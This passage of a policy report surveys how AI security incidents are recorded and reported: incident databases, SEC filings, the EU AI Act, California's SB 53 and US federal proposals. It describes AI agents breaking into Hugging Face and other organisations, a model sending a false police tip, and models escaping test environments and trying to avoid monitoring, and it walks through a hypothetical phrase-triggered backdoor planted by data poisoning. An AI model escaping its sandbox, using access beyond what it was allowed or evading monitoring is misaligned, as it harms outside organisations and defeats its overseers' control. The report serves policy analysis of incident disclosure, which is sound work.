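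*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collects 32 AI security incidents. A later comparison of databases by Bieringer and colleagues lists anonymous reports as the source of all 32, but the original paper says that it combined newly collected incidents with earlier reports. Fewer than 32 of the cases must therefore be new disclosures by companies.

Many of the incidents resulted from failures to follow established security and privacy practices. Grosse and colleagues suggest that controlling who can access a system may help somewhat against direct attacks on AI. This agrees with other evidence that attackers often choose simple methods. But 32 cases from people who agreed to share them can't show how common any method is.

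Companies can also add to the public record of an incident. The AIID stores some of their statements, such as Microsoft's apology for Tay, alongside the news reports. These statements can correct a date or explain what went wrong, but companies usually make them after the incident is public.

### Threat reports from AI developers

Large AI developers also publish reports on abuse they have detected, using account records and query logs that nobody else has. OpenAI's series, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, mainly covers how people use its models against others, so a count of attacks on AI would have to exclude most of its cases. Piao and colleagues welcome these reports but want companies to share data that outside researchers could study.

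Other publications by developers do concern attacks on AI, including Microsoft's review of instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and Google's search of the public web for prompt injections. Each covered one technique in one kind of data, so the two combined would not give a total for either company. The alleged copying of Anthropic's Claude is a case of model extraction. A developer is far better placed than a journalist to notice this kind of attack because the evidence is mostly queries to the developer's own service. The developer also decides whether and when to publish that evidence.

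## What companies tell investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States have less freedom to choose what they publish, because securities law requires them to tell investors about important risks and events. Anyone can read their filings for free on EDGAR, a website run by the US markets regulator, the SEC. But companies write these filings for people deciding whether to buy or sell shares, and the filings seldom mention a particular AI incident.

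### Filings and materiality

A US company files a Form 10-K every year, a Form 10-Q after each of the other three quarters, and a Form 8-K when certain important events happen. In the risk factors section of the 10-K, the company describes the main things that could go wrong. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites an average of 13 pages of risk-related content in recent filings by Fortune 500 companies. The 10-Q has to update the risk factors only if they have changed materially.

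Materiality also decides much of what goes into the other filings. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test the US Supreme Court set out in two cases. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, the company has to weigh both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

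A small company is far more likely than a large one to have to report an attack with the same expected cost. If an attack on a chatbot has a 10% chance of costing its owner $50 million, the expected cost is $5 million. That is a quarter of annual profit for a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. The law sets no fixed threshold for reporting, and damage to a company's reputation can matter as much as the direct cost. But most recorded AI incidents at listed companies involve very large ones. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*.

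### When an attack on AI is a reportable cyber incident

In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the four days don't include the time it takes to detect the attack or work out how much damage it did.

Meta, for example, says it discovered the Instagram takeovers on 31 May 2026. Even if it had decided that same day that the attack was material, a Form 8-K would not have been due until 4 June, about seven weeks after the first takeovers.

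The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through a company's information systems, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The same three properties define an AI security incident. The definition also covers systems a company uses but doesn't own, so a bank couldn't ignore an attack on its chatbot just because it rents the model.

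A prompt injection that makes an assistant send customer records to an outsider would clearly fall within the item. Other attacks are harder to classify. Somebody who plants false text on a public website hasn't broken into anything, even if a company later trains a model on the text. A fraudster who uploads a doctored photograph through an insurer's claims form has used the system in the normal way. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether either event is "unauthorised". A model that misprices loans because of a design mistake would normally fall outside the item.

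Even in a clear case, a company only has to report the incident under Item 1.05 if it is material. It must then describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but it can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. An analyst might therefore learn that an attack was expensive but not which technique the attacker used.

### Tracing 307 incidents into filings

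Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched companies' later filings for known AI incidents. They started with the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 companies that file with the SEC. The rest mostly involved private companies, unnamed actors or organisations that the researchers couldn't identify with confidence. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307.

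For each incident, the researchers searched the company's 8-K, 10-K and 10-Q filings over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found. They could identify only four of the incidents in the filings, or 1.3%. In three more cases, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. Counting these gives an upper bound of seven, or 2.3%, but all three are doubtful because an independent coder disagreed with the original classification of each.

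For another 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm. The language matched both the technology and the harm in 84 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. The researchers found nothing related for the remaining 22 incidents.

The incidents that companies reported to investors usually had large costs or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that relied on an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the seven appears to be an attack on an AI system. Such attacks are rare in the AIID, so the sample may contain few of them, and the overall rate is weak evidence of how often companies report attacks.

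To check their search method, Chincholikar and Chawla chose 40 incidents for which they had found no specific disclosure and read all the relevant filings in full. They found no missed disclosures, but with a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7.2%. At that rate, the search would have missed about 22 disclosures across all 300 such incidents, three times as many as the researchers found. Even then, roughly nine in ten incidents would be impossible to identify.

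The study did not cover earnings calls, company websites or notices to other authorities. Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general about the Instagram takeovers, for example, would not have counted.

### Matching 1,901 incidents by type of risk

*Whose Risks Count?* applies a more lenient test, which checks whether a company had warned of the same kind of harm. It uses a language model to sort incidents and passages from filings into 24 types of risk. It then compares each incident with the risk factors in force when the incident began and with the company's next annual or quarterly filing.

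For half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed it both before and after for 845 incidents, only after for 99 and only before for seven. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

Incidents seldom led companies to write more informative warnings. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after 845 incidents. In 378 of these cases, they left the passage about it unchanged, and in another 368 they revised the passage without adding anything about that type of risk.

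New warnings didn't usually follow a company's own incidents either. The researchers counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, and only 6% came within 12 months of an incident of that type at the same company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. By 2025, 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. A new warning about data poisoning is therefore weak evidence that anyone has poisoned that company's data.

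The paper also discusses a precedent from cybersecurity. Earlier studies found that companies' warnings about cyber risks were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

### Why the results look so different

Chincholikar and Chawla found that 97.7% of incidents were not identifiable in filings, while *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies never disclosed the type of risk in 50% of cases. Most of the gap comes from how the studies treat general warnings. Chincholikar and Chawla count an incident with only a general warning in the "disclosure shadow", while *Whose Risks Count?* counts it as disclosed if the type of risk matches.

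The table separates reports of the event from general warnings.

| | Chincholikar and Chawla | *Whose Risks Count?* |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 307 | 1,901 |
| Filings searched | Those from the next 12 months | Risk factors in force at the start, the next periodic filing and current reports |
| Company reported the event or its consequences | At most 7 (2.3%) | 33 (1.7%) |
| Only a general warning afterwards | 278 (90.6%) | 911 (47.9%) |
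| Neither | 22 (7.2%) | 957 (50.3%) |

The studies nearly agree on how rarely companies report the incident itself. They disagree about general warnings partly because Chincholikar and Chawla accept a passage that names either the same class of technology or the same class of harm as the incident. A sentence about harm from chatbots could therefore match many different chatbot incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* requires the passage to describe an AI harm of the same type. When Chincholikar and Chawla required both the technology and the harm to match, their figure for general warnings fell from 90.6% to 27.4%.

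The samples also differ. *Whose Risks Count?* includes foreign companies that file with the SEC, and its incidents go back to 2016, when few companies mentioned AI risks. It draws on AIM and the AIAAIC Repository too, so it probably includes many incidents that aren't in the AIID.

### Attacks on AI and Meta's warning

*Whose Risks Count?* classifies attacks on AI systems as risk type 2.2, which covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, model theft and poisoning. Cyberattacks made with AI belong to a different type. Type 2.2 is among the six types that companies disclosed most often, but even in each of these six, between 30% and 42% of incidents had no matching disclosure before or after. One would expect a fairly high rate of disclosure under the materiality test, because an attack on a company's AI can directly harm the company and its shareholders.

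The rate also depends on a low bar for disclosure. Under the coding rules, the phrase "risks related to cybersecurity" in a list of AI risks is enough to count as disclosure of type 2.2. Alphabet's January 2024 10-K includes cybersecurity in such a list, along with harmful content, inaccuracies and discrimination. An investor could not tell from that list whether anyone had attacked one of Alphabet's AI systems.

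Two language models independently checked how well such passages matched 94 incidents, of all types, that the study had counted as disclosed both before and after. One model rated the best passage as specific to the same kind of system or use in 46 cases, only general in 43, and not describing the harm at all in five. A stricter test would therefore have lowered the study's estimate of how much companies disclose.

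The paper's example of type 2.2 is the hacking of Instagram accounts that began in April 2026. The study counts the risk as already disclosed because Meta's 10-K of 29 January 2026 had warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". That classification is generous, since the takeovers weren't prompt injection in the usual sense.

Meta's next quarterly filing, on 30 April, slightly strengthened the warning. It said that Meta's AI work had introduced additional risks, where the January filing had said that it "may introduce" them. Meta also added AI agents to the list of those whom outsiders might trick into giving away information. The study counts these changes as disclosure after the incident, even though the filing didn't mention the takeovers.

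The researchers remark that Meta added AI agents to its filing without acknowledging that the risk had materialised. But by Meta's account it discovered the attack a month after the filing, so it couldn't have reported it then. The researchers check the first filing after the harm began, whether or not the company knew about the harm by then. They looked separately for current reports about each incident, and their classification of this case indicates that they found none.

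In the study's data, a company can have a perfect disclosure record for an attack it never reported to investors. Neither of the filings the study used for the Meta case includes the method, the dates or the number of people affected. Those details came from journalists and Meta's notices to state authorities.

### What silence can show

A company could fairly reply that its filings are meant to inform investors, not to serve as a register of incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla say much the same. An incident may be too small to matter to investors, may involve the company only indirectly, or may already be public. US law imposed no general duty to report AI incidents during the period they studied. Their results don't show that any company broke the law, and *Whose Risks Count?* gives the same caveat about the incidents it classes as "missed".

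The law also distinguishes silence from misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision that investors can't use one of the main anti-fraud provisions to sue a company for silence alone, even if SEC rules required it to disclose the information. The SEC can still enforce those rules.

A company is in more legal danger if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018 Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million for failing to disclose a huge data breach. Facebook agreed to pay $100 million in 2019 for misleading investors about the misuse of user data. Similar reasoning could apply to a company that warns that prompt injection "could" expose customer data when it knows this has already happened, though neither case concerned an attack on AI. US appeals courts differ on how far the principle extends, and the Supreme Court has left the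 question open.

Filings would be a poor record of new attack methods even if every company complied fully. Suppose an attacker uses a new kind of prompt injection to steal ten customers' records from a company worth $2 trillion. The company's shareholders would probably not consider the theft important, but other companies would want to know about it immediately because the same method might work on their own systems.

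### An AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues propose a separate item on Form 8-K for material AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. Companies would report incidents that meaningfully affect their operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error that forces the company to compensate or otherwise help customers, and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. They also want a standing section on AI in the 10-K, with machine-readable labels to make companies easier to compare.

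A dataset of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings covers 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters such as agreements and financial results, and few concerned failures. A language model classified about two-thirds of the filings with usable text as positive in tone.

An AI item would remove some doubt about what counts as a cyber incident. If poisoned public data ruined a company's main product, the company would have to report a material loss whether or not anyone had gained unauthorised access. Researchers could also look for AI incidents in one place instead of searching through thousands of filings.

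The proposed item probably wouldn't reveal many more attacks, however, because it would keep the materiality test. Zillow and General Motors reported their large losses without such an item, and a material theft of data through a hijacked assistant already falls under Item 1.05. A small attack on a very large company would still go unreported. None of the proposal's examples is specifically an attack. Unless the SEC asked companies to name the technique, a filing labelled "AI incident" might not show whether the cause was poisoning, prompt injection or an ordinary software failure.

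Private companies would also be exempt from the new item. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the proposal appeared in October 2025. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the SEC except Alphabet. Strauss and colleagues therefore want to make it harder for large companies to stay outside the reporting system. A 2012 law raised the number of shareholders that triggers registration from 500 to 2,000 and excluded employees who received their shares as pay from that count.

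Strauss and colleagues think that the cybersecurity rule has worked and that companies now disclose incidents in a more timely and comparable way. They partly credit strong enforcement, which may be weakening. According to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*, banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the 8-K requirement. That November the SEC dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds over cybersecurity disclosures.

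The SEC seems unlikely to add an AI disclosure item soon. Its chair has favoured the general materiality test over AI-specific rules. In January 2026 he opened a review of the main disclosure rules, partly to avoid "compelling the disclosure of immaterial information" (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists simpler annual cybersecurity disclosures among the possible changes.

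In May the SEC also proposed letting companies report every six months, on a new Form 10-S, instead of every quarter, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026). Atkins notes in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that companies would still choose how often to announce their earnings. But if a company discovered an attack just after one periodic report and didn't file an 8-K, investors might wait about six months, instead of three, for the next report. Before the proposal, Strauss and colleagues had argued that companies should have to disclose more about important events as they happened if quarterly reporting ended.

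## What companies must report to authorities

Some laws require AI companies to report incidents to a public authority, even if the press doesn't cover them and shareholders wouldn't care. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. China's rules are mainly about content. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a provider there must remove unlawful output, retrain the model where necessary and tell the authorities. California's law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

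In Europe and the US, whether a company must report an AI incident depends mostly on how much harm it has caused and very little on the method of attack. A company can therefore discover a serious attack on its model without having to report it to any authority.

### Who must report, and when

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The other, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, so Article 73 has little effect yet.

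Both articles use the term "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised it for this.

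Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to help show they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a company discovered an incident on 1 March and resolved it on 1 June, the final report might not arrive until 31 July.

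The code calls for much more detail than most public databases contain, including the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. It also requires companies to search news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their own models. A public record could therefore prompt an official report, although that report would not normally become public.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

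- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

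Only the category on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. The main difference is the deadline, which *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives as 15 days for California and 72 hours for the other two states.

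| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (mostly from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident happened | No routine publication |
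| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An annual summary of anonymised, combined data from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |

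The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum EU fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

All these deadlines depend on when the company learns of the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while Anthropic was testing it in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew what had happened. A rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would probably have made little difference.

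### A poisoned model with no injury yet

Suppose that in December 2026 an engineer at an AI developer discovers a backdoor in one of its deployed models during a routine review. The model is large enough to fall under both Article 55 and SB 53. An attacker poisoned it by planting documents on public websites, and the model learned from them to write code with a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Nobody has been injured, and the company finds no sign that anyone has used the phrase.

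The company almost certainly has nothing to report under SB 53. The poisoning arguably altered the model's parameters without permission, but the tampering category also requires a death or bodily injury. A lawyer could try the deception category, since the backdoor stayed hidden during testing. However, the attacker, rather than the model, deceived the company, and the company would also have to conclude that the backdoor showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

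The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. From January 2027, the result would be the same under those laws, because their shorter deadlines apply only once an incident meets the definition.

Article 55 is less clear. A security hole that nobody has exploited has not led to any of the four kinds of harm, so on a plain reading there is no serious incident. But Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. If the attacker had done the same damage to the model by breaking into the developer's servers and altering the training data, the company would have suffered a breach and might well report it. In this example the attacker only put text on websites that a crawler later copied, so it is doubtful that a breach took place.

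Article 73 does not require providers of most high-risk systems to report incidents until December 2027. After that, providers would have to report only serious incidents, and they may not know how the underlying model was trained. For example, a company that sells recruitment software may have built it on somebody else's poisoned model and know nothing about the training data.

The incident could be reportable in Europe, even without any injury, if the hidden phrase made the recruitment software reject applicants from one ethnic group. That could infringe EU laws against discrimination, which would give the model's developer a much stronger reason to notify the AI Office.

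If somebody used the backdoor to steal personal data, older laws would apply too. The EU's data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator, and US states have their own rules on data breaches. Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general about the Instagram takeovers was one such notice. A listed company would also have to consider whether the theft was material to investors. These reports would describe the stolen data, but they might not mention data poisoning.

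Companies that only use the model have even fewer duties. Article 55 and the state laws apply to developers, so if a bank that rents the model finds the backdoor first, these rules don't require the bank to tell anyone.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The most prominent test of these rules so far was a breach that did not involve poisoning. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said an autonomous agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

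The incident shows how the reporting rules handle a serious, well-publicised event. It provides no evidence of how well companies detect or record poisoning, because AI systems carried out the attack and were not its target.

California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar view in July, though with less certainty. The breach caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, so only the category on deception could apply, and it has several conditions:

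1. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide this.
2. The behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on set tasks and did not, as far as they knew, plan for an attack on a real company.
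3. The incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach was a long way from the mass injury or damage that the law describes.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether these conditions apply, even though reporting is meant to obtain that kind of information. The same problem would arise with a backdoor, because a developer that has just found one may not know who planted it, what else it does or how many customers it has affected.

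The law's high reporting threshold arguably spares the state from sorting through trivial reports. The Hugging Face breach became public despite that threshold because the victim noticed it and both companies chose to disclose it, but a poisoned model may have no victim who notices.

Even under a lower threshold, the required report would not have been enough to explain the breach. Arnold and Llerena observe that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Such a report would not show how long OpenAI took to detect the breach or whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, so its voluntary disclosures went further than California would have required.

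OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach met the definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

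Whether the Act covers unreleased models is also disputed. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act's duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before release. OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The exemption might cover the unreleased model, but the argument for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker if it was already on the EU market.

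This dispute would not arise for the poisoned model in the example above because it is already in use. But if the developer found the backdoor before release, even the EU's reporting duty might not apply, although the same poisoned data could have reached other companies' models.

The AI Office's reporting template may reduce the legal risk to companies of notifying the office. According to act legal, the Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company can therefore report as a precaution while maintaining that it did nothing wrong.

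A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Two companies with the same kind of incident could therefore decide differently whether to report it, and a count of formal reports would partly reflect how cautious their lawyers are.

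### Information requests and planned investigations in the EU

Authorities can ask for more information after receiving a report. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews article, says the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said they covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

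Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, call this step an investigation, but it was probably less formal. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

These powers could produce far better information than a short incident report, because the AI Office can ask about logs, dates and earlier warnings. But outsiders may never see the answers. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. If a developer told the AI Office about a new way to poison training data, another company using the same data source might not hear about it.

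The AI Office also needs a reason to ask. In these two cases, the companies' disclosures and extensive press coverage gave it one. The office would probably have neither if a developer had decided that a hidden backdoor was not reportable.

### The US federal process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break into other systems, according to Fischer and Presta. They give two examples of what companies did without a clear requirement. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and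 did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The White House began pressing for faster disclosure in October 2026, after Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had meant the model to use a practice copy of the form. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

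"Must" suggests a legal duty, but without a federal reporting law the demand probably relies on political pressure. That may still work, since large AI companies want government contracts and a say in future regulation. "Immediately" is hard to interpret when a company's model has been poisoned. It could mean the day an engineer sees strange output, or the day, perhaps weeks later, when the company confirms that somebody tampered with its data.

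In mid-October the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

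The agencies focus on what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes actions that an outside attacker directed, so prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer explains that the agencies treat the AI system as the source of a control incident, while a traditional cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information.

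A backdoor that an attacker planted would probably not count as a control incident either. If the poisoned model wrote insecure code after seeing the hidden phrase, it would be doing what the attacker had trained it to do. But until the company found evidence of tampering, the behaviour could look like an agent acting on its own, and the company might report a control incident that later turned out to be an attack.

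The guidance could help settle such cases. Hoefer writes that it asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and look for root causes. It also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A company that followed the advice would have better evidence of an attack even if the event did not fit the definition.

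In a separate federal effort, NIST held a May workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers cybersecurity attacks that target AI systems, alongside misuse and malfunctions. NIST lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work, so the effort has not yet produced a working reporting system.

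Congress is also considering a voluntary channel that would suit the case of the poisoned model better. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on 18 June 2026. According to the House Science Committee, it would direct NIST to set up a programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, with common definitions and a national database. The company in the example could report the backdoor as a flaw without showing that it had harmed anyone.

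The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Even if the bill passed, NIST would have up to three years to assess the new system and send its findings to Congress, according to the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross. The database might be useful much sooner, but only if companies chose to contribute.

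Two other House bills would make reporting mandatory. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones. Because the bill covers security breaches, it could apply to some poisoning cases before anyone is injured, though the department would set the exact thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would create national standards for incident reporting and other safety duties, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

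### Tens of thousands of incidents under review

These rules would reveal only a small part of what happens inside AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources mentioned models that had escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. Some of the incidents occurred in internal tests and others in the real world.

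The "security incidents" in the headline concern models' own behaviour rather than attacks on AI, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Many would therefore be hazards or near misses under the OECD's definitions, and others might be ordinary test results.

The number is also less surprising given how much testing companies do. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and others run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of experiments, where Claude Opus 5.5 could complete the task only by escaping its test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. If a company saw problematic behaviour at that rate across a million runs, it would have 15,000 cases.

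Under the current rules, companies would have to report very few of these cases, because most caused no known harm. If companies had to report all of them, and an official spent ten minutes on each of 20,000 reports, reading them would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A small team could read them all but could investigate only a fraction of the cases.

Some of these incidents could be unrecognized cases of poisoning, though Mills does not indicate that anyone has found one. A company that sorted the incidents only by what the model did would probably miss such cases.

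## Why incident reports are hard to compare and analyse

Suppose two companies each report that their AI coding assistant has started writing the same security hole into programs. An analyst wants to know whether somebody poisoned a model that both companies use. If the reports give each model's exact version and the sources of its training data, parameters and code, the analyst can look for a shared version or source. If the reports record only that an assistant produced insecure code, the analyst can't tell whether the cause was one attack, two attacks or two ordinary bugs.

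The analyst would also want to know what access the attacker had, which defences were in place, whether the attack is reproducible, and whether it would work on other systems. Public records seldom contain this detail. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2026 and finds that most reports contain only core metadata.

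### A form with 30 questions

To design their reporting form for attacks on AI, Bieringer and colleagues called twelve specialists in mid-2024 and asked what each would want in a report. The specialists came from fields such as security, governance and market oversight. Half wanted to know whether the attacker had acted deliberately, but only a quarter asked for the exact model version or the defences in place.

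The form describes the weakness separately from the incident, so a company could describe a weakness once and link each new incident to it. Apart from a short appendix for comments and links to similar cases, it has four parts:

- **Metadata** covers the identifier, the reporter, the date and the links between incidents and vulnerabilities.
- **System and vulnerability** covers the model, its intended use, the origin of its data, parameters and code, and the method of attack. For a language model, it also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model.
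- **Incident** covers how people were using the system, who had access to what, which defences existed and whether the attacker acted on purpose.
- **Implications** covers broken rules, harm, the effect on security and the risk to other systems.

The table applies these four parts to the takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot. The answers come from the AIID's record, as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?*, and from Meta's description of the attack. "Missing" means the quoted record doesn't include the answer, though another public source might.

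| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier | Incident 1510 |
| | Reporter | Journalists, then Meta in notices to state authorities |
| | Date | 31 May 2026 in the AIID; about 17 April according to Meta |
| | Linked vulnerability | **Missing** |
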